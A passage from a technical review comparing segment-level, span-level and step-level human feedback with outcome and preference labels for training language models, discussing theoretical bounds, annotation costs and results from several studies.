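*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to problems with too many states to list. Du and colleagues' agent learns a separate reward for every combination of state and action. Here the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so the agent learns only the d weights. The pattern is the same, with a factor of exp(H·r_max/2m) for binary labels and no effect of m beyond logarithmic factors for sum labels.

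Their simulations used 24-step episodes and between 1 and 24 segments. Regret fell substantially with more segments under binary labels and changed only mildly under sum labels. The drop is weaker evidence for the exponential factor than Liu and colleagues take it to be. They set r_max to 0.1, so H·r_max was only 2.4 and the factor could fall only from 3.3 to 1.05. Once this factor is combined with √m, the bound is lowest at two or three segments and higher at 24 than at one. Their lower bound does not cover this case, since it requires r_max to be at least 0.5. Some of the drop may instead come from the algorithm, which explores by adding random noise to its reward estimates in an amount that depends on m.

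Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose segments of different lengths, for example to fit the content of an episode. A segment of length ℓ contributes roughly exp(ℓ·r_max) to their bound, so a single long segment can dominate it. With r_max = 0.5, four segments of six steps contribute a total of about 89, while three segments of three steps and one of fifteen contribute about 1,830. Equal segments therefore give the lowest bound, and they also had the lowest regret in simulations with four and six segments. They do not settle whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments. Sentences and reasoning steps are rarely equal in length, so anyone labelling text would have to weigh this result against how easy natural units are to judge.

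### When totals can replace step labels

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares outcome and process supervision on a fixed collection of outputs. The outcome label is the output's total reward. The method fits a reward model whose step scores add up to the known totals, much as the three solutions above determined the values of A, B and C. The reward model then fills in the missing step labels, which any algorithm designed for step labels can use.

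The result assumes that each outcome label equals the sum of the step rewards, that the family of reward models the developers consider includes the true one, and that the collection covers the steps a better policy would take. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step and how often the collection contains it. With n outputs, the reward model's error in estimating a policy's value is at most proportional to H^1.5 × √(C/n), where H is the horizon, or number of steps in an output. The number of outputs needed for process supervision also grows with C, so they conclude that outcome supervision is no harder, "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

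Earlier analyses typically required coverage of whole outputs, a much stronger condition. If a new policy chooses each of 20 independent steps twice as often as the old one, C is 2, but the ratio for the complete output is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues also had to rule out errors that cancel, as when a reward model scores one step too high and another too low by the same amount. Their proof relies on many outputs passing through the same intermediate state and then continuing differently, so errors that cancel in one continuation would show up in the totals of others.

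The coverage assumption is the weakest part of the theory for language models. If each token is a step, the state is the entire text so far, so different texts are always different states. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case covering the steps is essentially the same as covering whole outputs. The advantage returns only if different texts can count as the same state, for example when two derivations reach the same equation in different words.

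Polynomial factors can also make a big difference to someone paying for labels. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that outcome labels require on the order of H⁴/ε² outputs, where H is the number of steps and ε is the acceptable loss. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the requirement by 16. Using outcome labels instead of step labels adds one factor of H, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid it. For ten-step outputs, that means at least ten times as many outputs in the worst case. If judging each step took as long as judging a whole output, step labels would also take ten times as long per output, so outcome labels would take at least as much annotation time in total. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the ratio lower, at about 6.7 times as many outputs for chains of 20 steps. Step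 labels would then save time only if checking all 20 steps took less than 6.7 times as long as one verdict.

Different assumptions about noise explain why this penalty seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that extra segments hardly help with sum labels. In their model, each step adds independent noise, so the typical error in a total grows only with the square root of H. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and H that is right on average, so its error can grow in proportion to H. Human ratings of long answers may well be closer to this harder case, because one misunderstanding can distort the whole rating.

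A right-or-wrong verdict on a final answer doesn't fit the assumption about sums either, because a proof with nine correct steps and one wrong one doesn't earn nine tenths of a pass. Ren and Xie also analysed outcomes that succeed only if every step does, and found that learning may require on the order of 2^H outputs for H steps, even with good coverage of individual steps. That is about a thousand outputs for ten steps and a million for twenty. If a beginner guesses at every step between a right move and a wrong one, only about one ten-step solution in 1,024 is correct, and labelling the others "wrong" gives almost no clue about which step to change. A model that gets each step right 93% of the time solves about half of these problems, so verdicts on its answers are much more useful.

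Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, describes a related barrier in factory inspection and AI reasoning. If each stage blurs the difference between good and bad work at earlier stages, the final result becomes exponentially less informative about a stage as more stages follow it. In an example with 50 stages of chip production and 10,000 test wafers, final testing can trace faults back about 47 stages when each stage preserves 85% of the signal. At 90%, the limit is 72 stages, more than the whole process has, so final tests alone are enough. In the 85% case, testing ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages. Emadi places this setting outside Jia and colleagues' result because their coverage measure would grow exponentially with the number of stages.

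Emadi proposes adding checkpoints, which work best when evenly spaced if all stages blur the signal equally. This matches the result on equal segments, although the argument is different. If some stages blur the signal more, the checkpoints should be closer together there. Simply adding up step scores creates another problem, because a policy trained on the sum may learn to produce solutions that are only mostly right. Emadi points out that a 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step averages 99 correct steps but is completely correct only 37% of the time.

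### Preferences and the two theories

Jia and colleagues extend their result to preference pairs, but the error bound gains a factor of V_max × exp(2·V_max), where V_max is the highest possible total reward. The exponential part is 7.4 if V_max is 1 and about 26 billion if it is 12. They regard this exponential dependence as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof. As in the segment model, it arises because σ flattens at its ends.

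The two theories agree more than their headlines suggest. Both find that one total per output can be nearly enough when the total is a sum with modest noise, and both find an exponential penalty when the label is a yes/no choice over a wide range of rewards. Du and colleagues ask how much of that penalty shorter segments remove, while Jia and colleagues ask whether whole-output labels can work at all. Du and colleagues' agent also collects new data as it learns, whereas Jia and colleagues study fixed collections. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a fundamental gap between outcome labels and step labels when the agent collects new data, so the favourable result for fixed collections does not automatically carry over.

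A preference also has an advantage over a thumbs up for a whole output, because its probability depends on the difference between the two outputs' totals. If two long answers are worth 12 and 11 points, an annotator would approve either one almost every time but would prefer the better one 73% of the time. Developers can therefore stay on the steep part of σ by pairing answers of similar quality, without splitting them into segments. The exponential factor describes lopsided pairs, in which the winner is obvious and the label provides very little information. But close pairs are harder to judge, so they may take annotators longer.

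Jia and colleagues also analyse a way to get step labels without annotators when a program can check the final answer. The model writes many continuations of a partial solution, and the program counts how many succeed. If 60% succeed from just before a step and 20% from just after it, the step's advantage is the change, −0.4. Jia and colleagues prove that training on accurate advantages leads to the same best policy as training on the true rewards. Training on the success rate after each step (0.2 here) can lead to a policy that is worse by at least a third of the possible reward, partly because that rate also reflects progress made before the step. Where this method works, the relevant comparison is between the cost of human step labels and the cost of computing.

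### What the models leave out

The models do not account for annotator accuracy varying with segment length. Mistakes do the most damage to labels on long segments. In the example with one thumb per episode, the two policies got 6 and 20 thumbs down per million. If annotators also pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, the counts would be about 10,006 and 10,020, a difference that is practically impossible to detect. With four segments, the same error rate would give thumbs-down rates of 5.6% and 7.2%, which are still clearly different. But shorter segments are not always easier to judge. Judgements of clauses in long summaries were more consistent than overall ratings, while translators marking single words agreed poorly. The segment length that gives the most accurate labels may therefore not be the best one for learning.

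The models also measure labelling in episodes or labels, not hours. The time formula above assumes that the annotator reads each output once and then spends a fixed time on each label. This assumption did not hold for the clauses of long summaries, where annotators were slower at the start. If each segment requires its own search through a source document, labelling takes a larger share of the total time, so φ rises towards 1 and the best number of segments falls towards half of H·r_max. If one careful reading is enough for all the labels, the best number stays close to H·r_max.

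Finally, some qualities belong to no single segment. An answer about a medicine might explain the dose correctly but omit a dangerous interaction with another drug. Every sentence would deserve a positive label, so the labels would add up to a high total. Two paragraphs may also each be reasonable and still contradict each other. Both theories treat the true reward of an output as the sum of the rewards for its steps, so neither can represent an omission or a contradiction except by lowering the reward for some step. Dividing the answer into more segments would not help. Annotators would also need to label the whole answer, or an aspect of it such as completeness.

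## Span labels against preferences on long texts

Labels on segments cannot mark what an answer leaves out, so Wu and colleagues had their annotators mark irrelevant passages and factual errors where they occurred, but judge completeness for the answer as a whole. The same annotators also gave ordinary preferences between whole answers, and the researchers trained a model on each kind of label. CH-Wang and colleagues made the same comparison in 2025 with longer answers and a larger model. Because both studies collected both kinds of label from people and trained on both, they come closest to measuring how much span labels help on long texts per hour of annotator time.

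### Marking errors in answers to factual questions

Wu and colleagues used ambiguous factual questions, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July, and Arthur Meighen held it after him. Each question came with Wikipedia passages that contained the answer. A good answer covers every valid reading of the question and adds some background. This takes about 65 words, which is long only by the standards of question answering. They first trained T5-large, a language model with under a billion parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered about 2,850 other questions, and annotators labeled those answers.

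For the fine-grained labels, annotators saw one answer per question. They highlighted each error and chose one of five types: irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, contradicted by the passages, or not supported by them. For a contradiction, they also entered the number of the passage sentence that proved it. They then listed the passage sentences whose content was missing from the answer, and rewrote the answer to fix everything they had found. For the preference labels, annotators saw four answers per question and compared all six pairs, with ties allowed. They were instructed to consider every error they could find, but not to mark any.

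Each task took about six minutes and paid about $1.65 per question, or 285 hours and $4,700 per format over 2,850 questions. This makes it a rare comparison at equal annotator time. In the fine-grained task, however, annotators marked only one answer per question. Marking all four would take well over six minutes, but less than four times as long because annotators need to read the passages only once.

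The six minutes almost certainly include rewriting the answer, because the instructions in the paper's appendix list correction as the second step of the same task, and the workers received one payment for the whole task. Wu and colleagues don't report how long marking alone took. In the translation study by Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, typing corrections took five times as long as marking. If corrections took two of the six minutes here, collecting only the marks would save a third of the cost.

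The match between the two times is also less exact than it looks. "About six minutes" could mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5, so one format could take up to 18% longer than the other. The researchers chose their 15 workers with a test of error marking, so the people who did the preference task had been selected for the other task. Annotators in both tasks could also look at a human-written answer to each question, which takes about 15 minutes to write, and the six minutes don't include that time. Wu and colleagues say their method would not need these answers in practice, but without them annotators would have to work out for themselves what a complete answer should contain, which would probably take longer.

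### How accurate the reward models were

The researchers trained three fine-grained reward models and one preference model, each built on the small text encoder Longformer-base. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, estimated from the training data.

| Reward model | Training examples | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 15,438 sub-sentences, 48% with an error | 69.6% | 52% |
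| Factual errors | 5,011 sentences, 32% with an error | 77.8% | 68% |
| Completeness | 6,821 pairs of answers | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | 14,981 pairs of answers | 57.2% | 50% |

The preference model is barely better than chance, even though it had more pairs than the completeness model. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge long answers less consistently as a whole than on one specific fault. Annotators also agreed more on each type of error than on comparisons. Two annotators agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for facts and 85% of answers for completeness. They agreed poorly on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers converted the highlights into labels for whole sentences or parts of sentences before training.

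The accuracies measure performance on four different tasks, so the 14-point gap between 70.9% and 57.2% overstates the advantage of detailed labels. The completeness pairs came from a program rather than from human comparisons. The program matched each part of the annotator's corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled, did the same for four new answers from the model, and ranked those answers by how well their matched sentences overlapped with the corrected answer's. The completeness model learned to predict this calculated overlap, which is much more consistent than human opinion. The factual model has the highest accuracy but beats guessing by only 10 points, compared with 18 for relevance.

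The labeled answers also came from a weak model, which favors fine-grained labels. Nearly half of the sub-sentences contained a relevance error, so each relevance verdict could provide close to the maximum of 1 bit of information, and 75% of the answers were incomplete. With a stronger model, most segments would have no errors, and the same six minutes of labeling would yield less information.

### How the trained models behaved

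The researchers then used PPO to train T5-large with each set of reward models. For comparison, they also trained a model on all 3,853 human-written answers. The next table gives the automatic scores on the test questions. These scores come from the fine-grained reward models, which favours the model trained with those reward models.

| Training | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
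|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written answers (starting model) | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Starting model plus preference rewards | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Starting model plus fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 3,853 human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |

Even by these scores, the preference rewards achieved about half of the factual improvement (3.2 of 6.7 points) and 80% of the improvement in completeness. A reward model that picks the better answer only 57% of the time can evidently still guide training, because its errors partly cancel over thousands of answers. Unlike the fine-grained rewards, however, the preference rewards made the answers less relevant.

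Human annotators marked errors in 200 test answers and found the same ranking. The fine-grained model made the fewest factual errors, and the preference model made more irrelevant or repetitive statements than the starting model. Annotators rated the fine-grained model's answer as more complete than the preference model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with 71% tied. If the 200 questions are a fair sample, the 10-point lead has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points, so it is probably not due to chance.

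The two models were much closer on overall preference. Of 200 questions, annotators preferred the fine-grained model's answer on 61 (30.5%) and the preference model's on 49 (24.5%), and called the other 90 (45%) a tie. The 95% interval for the 6-point lead runs from about −4 to +16, so chance could easily account for it. Wu and colleagues point out that the preference model might have been expected to win, because it was trained on this kind of judgement. For equal annotator time, the span labels led to fewer errors of the kinds that the annotators marked and at least similar overall quality.

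Span labels also gave developers control over the trade-offs. An overall preference fixes the balance between brevity and completeness at whatever the annotators favoured, whereas separate reward models let developers set it. Reducing the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 to 110 tokens and raised the share of factually clean sentences from 76% to 86%, while the share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 64% to 43%. Removing the relevance model produced answers of 179 tokens that copied large parts of the passages. A developer who wants a different balance can retrain the policy without collecting new labels. The developer still has to choose the weights, and Wu and colleagues searched over many combinations to find theirs, a round of tuning that the preference model did not get.

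Other researchers can also reuse such labels. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which adapts DPO to several objectives at once, reused the dataset and the published reward models for relevance, facts and completeness. The 285 hours therefore supported more than one experiment, although the reused dataset also included preferences from the same project.

### Why the toxicity result says nothing about annotator time

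The largest improvement in the paper by Wu and colleagues is in the toxicity experiment. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continued web text that tends to provoke offensive replies. The researchers drew four continuations per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.192 before reward training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text and 0.081 after training with a reward per sentence. The sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent. Both versions took their rewards from the existing Perspective detector, so the gain is purely in training-step efficiency.

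The arithmetic of the rewards shows how little the difference has to do with labels. Let P be the detector's toxicity score. Each sentence earns the drop in P that it causes, so for a text of three sentences the rewards add up to

[P(nothing) − P(1)] + [P(1) − P(1, 2)] + [P(1, 2) − P(1, 2, 3)] = P(nothing) − P(1, 2, 3)

All the intermediate scores cancel, so this sum differs only by a constant from 1 − P(1, 2, 3), the single reward for the whole text. Apart from that constant, the sentence version changed only when the reward was given, placing each part closer to the sentence that caused it. Any reward model that gives sensible scores to unfinished texts can be used in this way, including one trained on holistic labels. The method works for toxicity, because an insult is toxic wherever the text stops, but less well for completeness, because every unfinished answer is incomplete.

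### Turning highlights into rewrites

A highlight shows the model what was wrong with a passage but doesn't provide a better version. CH-Wang and colleagues had the model write the better version. They took Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding requests about each one, such as designing a staff training programme from a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters, wrote two responses to each request.

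Four annotators read both responses, highlighted what they liked and disliked, and ticked their reasons in a pop-up list. They then chose the better response and briefly explained why. The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones, or 4.7 disliked spans per response. The average highlight was about 80 words long, so a span is usually closer to a short paragraph than a phrase.

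Llama then repaired its own response one disliked span at a time, with access to all the highlights and reasons. A program compared successive versions and rejected any sequence in which a step changed too much. In the earlier train-speed example, one step would correct the division and the resulting answer, and the next would remove the sentence about planes. If the original reply is v0 and the two revisions are v1 and v2, the study's methods would build preference pairs as follows.

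| Method | Pairs from the train example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | The better of two separate replies over the worse |
| First edits | v1 over v0 |
| Full rewrites | v2 over v0 |
| Stepwise edits | v1 over v0, and v2 over v1 |

Two separate replies usually differ in many ways, and one is rarely better in all of them, so a preference between them is hard to give and to interpret. The four annotators agreed only moderately on such choices (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Successive versions of the same reply, by contrast, differ in only one place, and the annotator has already explained why the old text was worse. Annotators also do not have to write the correction, which CH-Wang and colleagues consider mentally demanding, though some projects on vision-language models do pay people to correct the wrong segments themselves.

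### The 36 extra seconds

CH-Wang and colleagues attribute the small gap between the full procedure (455 seconds) and a plain comparison (419 seconds) to the careful reading that the comparison already requires. That would explain why highlighting needs little extra reading, but it does not account for the time spent clicking. Each pair received an average of 10.4 highlights, with 3.8 reasons ticked for each. The extra 36 seconds allow about 3.5 seconds per highlight to drag the cursor, read the list, tick about four boxes and save.

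The film-review annotators in the study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko took an extra 5 to 13 seconds per highlight, and they didn't have to tick reasons for their highlights. At that rate, 10.4 highlights would add 52 to 135 seconds, making the full procedure 12% to 32% slower instead of 9%. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators may have made up some time at the end, since it is easier to choose between two responses when the faults of both are already marked. The two average times behind the 9% figure may also come from different items or people, because CH-Wang and colleagues don't report how many plain comparisons they timed or who made them. The 9% is therefore best read as a low estimate.

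### What the rewrites bought

Before comparing the methods, the researchers trained Llama on the final rewrites as examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Every method started from this fine-tuned model except ordinary preferences, which started from the original Llama. Four people then judged 263 pairs of responses to 40 new requests. An automatic judge based on GPT-4 compared every pair of models on 138 new requests.

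The results use Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In the table, pairs per hour is the number of training pairs each method produces from an hour of annotation at the reported speeds. The interval is the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rating between a method and stepwise edits, which had the highest rating.

| Trained on | Pairs per hour | Elo, human judges | Interval for the difference | Elo, automatic judge |
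|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original Llama) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on final rewrites only | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preferences | 8.6 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 15.8 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 15.8 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 15.8 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 74 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

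Stepwise edits beat ordinary preferences by 169 points, so people would prefer the stepwise model's response about 73% of the time. The interval is wide, with preference rates from 51% to 81%, and the lead's lower bound is only just above zero. The automatic judge gave a larger lead of 253 points, or 81%, with an interval well above zero. The researchers calculated both intervals by resampling the test requests, so they reflect only the choice of requests, not the differences that would arise from retraining the models or hiring other annotators.

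The 9% increase in annotation time came with an improvement from 1465 to 1634, nearly eight times the gain that CH-Wang and colleagues give in a footnote. They compare 1634 with 1612, but 1612 is the score for full rewrites, which need the same highlights as stepwise edits and so take the same annotation time. That 22-point difference comes from using the highlights differently, and it is not statistically significant.

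The advantage of stepwise pairs over ordinary preferences comes mostly from their quality. Stepwise annotation yields 74 pairs an hour, against 8.6 for plain comparisons, but cutting the stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the human rating by only 14 points, and full rewrites did almost as well with 277 pairs. These results support the footnote's caution about "simply counting pairs". CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking a single span per response might be enough.

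That would make the labels cheaper, as would some of the other shortcuts they propose for future work. Annotators could read one response instead of two, skip the liked spans, which the model never rewrote, or leave out the reasons and have the model infer what was wrong. Reading only one response could save far more time than the other shortcuts, because most of the 419 seconds presumably goes on reading and weighing the two responses. If it cut the time to 300 seconds, the span labels would take less time than a preference.

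It is hard to tell from the published counts exactly how many hours each method took. Annotators saw responses two at a time, so 277 responses would fill about 139 items and provide only 139 preferences, but the results list 277 training pairs for ordinary preferences. If both figures are right, the preferences took 32 hours and the span labels less than 18. If each of the 277 responses came from a different item, the span labels took 35 hours, about three more than the preferences. Either way, the labelling took about a week of work, and running the pilot study and compiling the list of 39 reasons may well have taken longer.

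### Whether the human highlights caused the gain

The method using ordinary preferences differed from the others in more than its labels, because it was the only one that skipped the SFT stage. SFT alone had no measurable effect (its model scored 1377, against 1383 for the original Llama), so it can't have produced the 169 points by itself. It could still have made the later training on rewrites more effective by moving the model closer to the kind of text used in that training. Training on ordinary preferences from the same starting point would have settled this.

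The researchers also chose the training loss for each method separately, using validation data. DPO performed best for ordinary preferences, and a variant for very similar pairs performed best for the rest. Tuning each method this way is fair, but the choice of loss mattered a lot, because plain DPO on stepwise pairs sometimes made the model collapse. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implied scores. When the responses share nearly all their words, training can widen the gap while making both less probable, and the model drifts towards text that resembles neither. A developer who put the new labels into an existing DPO pipeline might see no gain.

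The most important missing comparison is one where Llama rewrites its responses without human highlights. A model that can repair a marked passage may also find some bad passages itself, and Llama was instructed to check the formatting at every step of the rewrite, whatever the annotator had marked. Some of the 147-point gap between ordinary preferences and full rewrites may therefore come from self-revision, which requires no annotator time. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried feedback from a model.

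*Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It tested how well a model could improve answers when given feedback of varying detail. Simply asking the model to improve an answer produced better answers than the originals. More specific requests did better, and detailed feedback from an error-detection model did best, beating detailed feedback from people. The experiment did not train a model on the revisions, so it does not show that a model trained on self-revised answers would match the 1634. But it makes human highlights look less essential than the comparison with ordinary preferences suggests. The study also found no lasting benefit from training its revising model on human preferences with DPO.

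A cheaper control would place the same number of highlights at random. In the translation study by Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, randomly marked words produced nearly half the improvement that human marks did. If random highlights with generic reasons also produced half the gain here, the human ones would account for about 85 of the 169 points. A gain of that size might still justify 36 seconds per item, but it would weaken the case for the slower, more detailed version of the task.

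Annotators' agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this reflects varied preferences rather than actual disagreement, because nobody asked the annotators to mark everything, and one who left a passage alone might still accept a colleague's complaint about it. They didn't test this, which would only have required showing annotators each other's highlights. The argument is plausible for rewriting, where any valid complaint leads to an improvement. Training a reward model to predict the exact highlights would be much harder, and Wu and colleagues could train theirs only after converting the highlights into labels for fixed segments.

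### Stronger preferences and later evidence

Both studies also compared span labels with a fairly basic use of preferences, in which people judge randomly sampled outputs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found random sampling wasteful when human labels are scarce, because many comparisons are redundant or uninformative. Its method pairs outputs with similar results so far, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and chooses the comparisons expected to be most informative. This method performed better than random sampling with substantially fewer labels.

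Wu and colleagues had annotators compare all six pairs among four answers, although five comparisons are always enough to rank four items if the judgements are consistent. Dropping the sixth would save little time, since annotators probably spend most of it reading the passages and answers. It might be better to spend the 285 hours comparing fewer answers on more questions, which would give the preference model more varied data. Choosing which responses to compare could matter more in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, where each comparison took seven minutes and the preference model had at most 277 of them. But to close a gap of 169 points, better pairing would have to roughly triple the 82-point gain that ordinary preferences achieved over the original Llama.

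Neither comparison appears to have been independently replicated with new annotators and new timings. Recent work has instead looked for other ways to get more information from each judgement. *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites the error labels of Wu and colleagues as an example of making preferences more informative, but collects feedback in ordinary language and uses it to fit a model with a small number of readable dimensions. This is close to asking annotators why they made a choice without asking which part of the text led to it. If reasons without locations worked as well, annotators could skip the highlighting, though writing a sentence may take longer than highlighting a passage.

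The evidence also comes from small models, T5-large and Llama-3.1-8B, which both made plenty of mistakes for annotators to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether their procedure would improve frontier models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and they tend to be harder to spot, so annotators would have to read and check more for each highlight. But a stronger model would also rewrite the marked passages better, which could make each highlight more valuable.

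## Step labels against final answers in mathematical reasoning

In both studies of long texts, span labels were compared with preferences that took annotators six or seven minutes per item. In mathematics, the alternative to step labels takes no annotator time if a problem has a known answer, because a program can compare that answer with the last line of a solution and mark it right or wrong. One stored answer is enough to grade any number of solutions to the same problem.

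This makes human step labels hardest to justify in mathematics. The break-even rule requires n_f/n_h to be smaller than c_h/c_f, which is zero when c_h is zero. Even if a reward model needed only a handful of step-labelled solutions, labelling them would take more annotator time than the free verdicts. Step labels are therefore worth collecting only if they achieve something that no number of free verdicts can.

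Checking final answers by program has weaknesses. A model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a form that the program doesn't recognise (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Right answers that come from wrong reasoning are a more serious problem. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who uses two face masks on each of three daily outings. Asked how many he uses in two days, a model correctly worked out 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and arrived at the right answer, 12. A program that checks only the final answer would accept this solution, which a teacher would mark wrong.

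### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind therefore measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. They tested a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers.

For the step labels, annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution written by the model. They marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. A program then labelled the earlier steps as correct and the rest as incorrect. In the train-speed example, one click on the division would label every step. This method produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, about six per solution.

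Labeling required some skill. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualification test of four solutions. The researchers later discarded all the labels from four of those 21, along with a few ambiguous problems, which removed about 20% of the data. They had also tried asking annotators to write a corrected version of the wrong step, but gave this up because the task was hard to specify and they couldn't easily measure agreement.

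They trained one reward model on final answers and another on the step labels. The step-trained model started from the outcome-trained one, so comparing the two shows what the human step labels added to the free final-answer labels. For each test question, the policy generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Every method also used the final answers of the training problems. The table shows the main results.

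| Training of the policy | Chooser | Human input besides final answers | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | Five worked examples | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | Written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained | Five worked examples | 16.6% | 12.4% |
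| Reinforcement learning on outcome-trained scores | Outcome-trained | Five worked examples | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating written solutions | Outcome-trained | Written solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Step-trained | Written solutions, step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome-trained scores | Outcome-trained | Written solutions | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step-trained scores | Step-trained | Written solutions, step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

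Training on final answers alone led to nearly as few wrong final answers as training to imitate written solutions, with error rates of 23.5% and 22.3%. When a reward model trained on outcomes chose among the model's answers, the error rates were 16.6% and 14.8%. A person writes 1 to 4 tokens for a final answer and hundreds for a full solution.

Reasoning errors differed much more. Without written solutions to imitate, training directly on final answers produced flawed reasoning behind at least 12.4% of the correct answers, compared with 3.8% for the process-based method with the lowest final-answer error. Out of 1,000 problems, the model trained on final answers would get 834 right, 103 of them with flawed reasoning. The process-based model would get 871 right, 33 of them with flawed reasoning. It would therefore get 37 more answers right, and 107 more with both a right answer and sound reasoning.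 Someone building a tutoring tool would care about the difference of 107, while someone who can check each answer at a glance would care about the difference of 37.

Training the policy on scores from an outcome-trained reward model, instead of directly on final answers, closed most of this gap without human step labels and brought reasoning error down to 5.5%. The reward model had learned something close to checking steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to results that look good.

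The 3.8% model had also imitated written solutions, which the 12.4% model had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Among policies trained only by imitating written solutions, using the step-trained reward model instead of the outcome-trained one to choose solutions lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% and reasoning error from 4.4% to 3.5%. The drop in reasoning error is about two of the 200 solutions that annotators checked for each model. After reinforcement learning, the step-trained version was slightly worse on both measures. The 1,560 solutions with step labels therefore brought no clear gain over the free final-answer labels.

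Reasoning errors are also hard to measure. Two annotators agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step in the training solutions, most of which had wrong answers. On solutions with right answers, they agreed on whether the reasoning was sound 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. The 12.4% figure is an average that would fall to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rise to 22.8% if one was enough. Human labels are thus least reliable on right answers with wrong reasoning, the one kind of error that checking the final answer always misses. Measuring this error took 4,000 readings (200 solutions from each of ten models, each read twice), more than the roughly 2,400 that went into the training labels.

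### Competition problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4), far more labels, and problems from MATH, a much harder dataset than GSM8K. Annotators saw the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. They labelled each step as positive, neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative, and stopped at the first negative one.

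The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers then removed quality-control items and solutions that annotators couldn't finish, leaving about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions in the dataset, called PRM800K. The paper doesn't report annotation times, but at ten seconds per label the full collection would have taken about 3,000 hours.

In the first phase, annotators judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many alternatives were repetitive, and annotators spent a lot of time supervising long, uninteresting solutions, so the researchers switched to complete, pre-written solutions after collecting about 5% of the dataset.

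Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by generating up to 1,860 solutions per problem with one fixed model, using a reward model to select the best one, and checking that solution's final answer by program. They did not train a policy with the reward models. The step-trained model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The solutions it selected had correct final answers on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The outcome-trained model did only slightly better than a majority vote.

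They also tested both reward models on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with each model choosing among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome-trained | Step-trained | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
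| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

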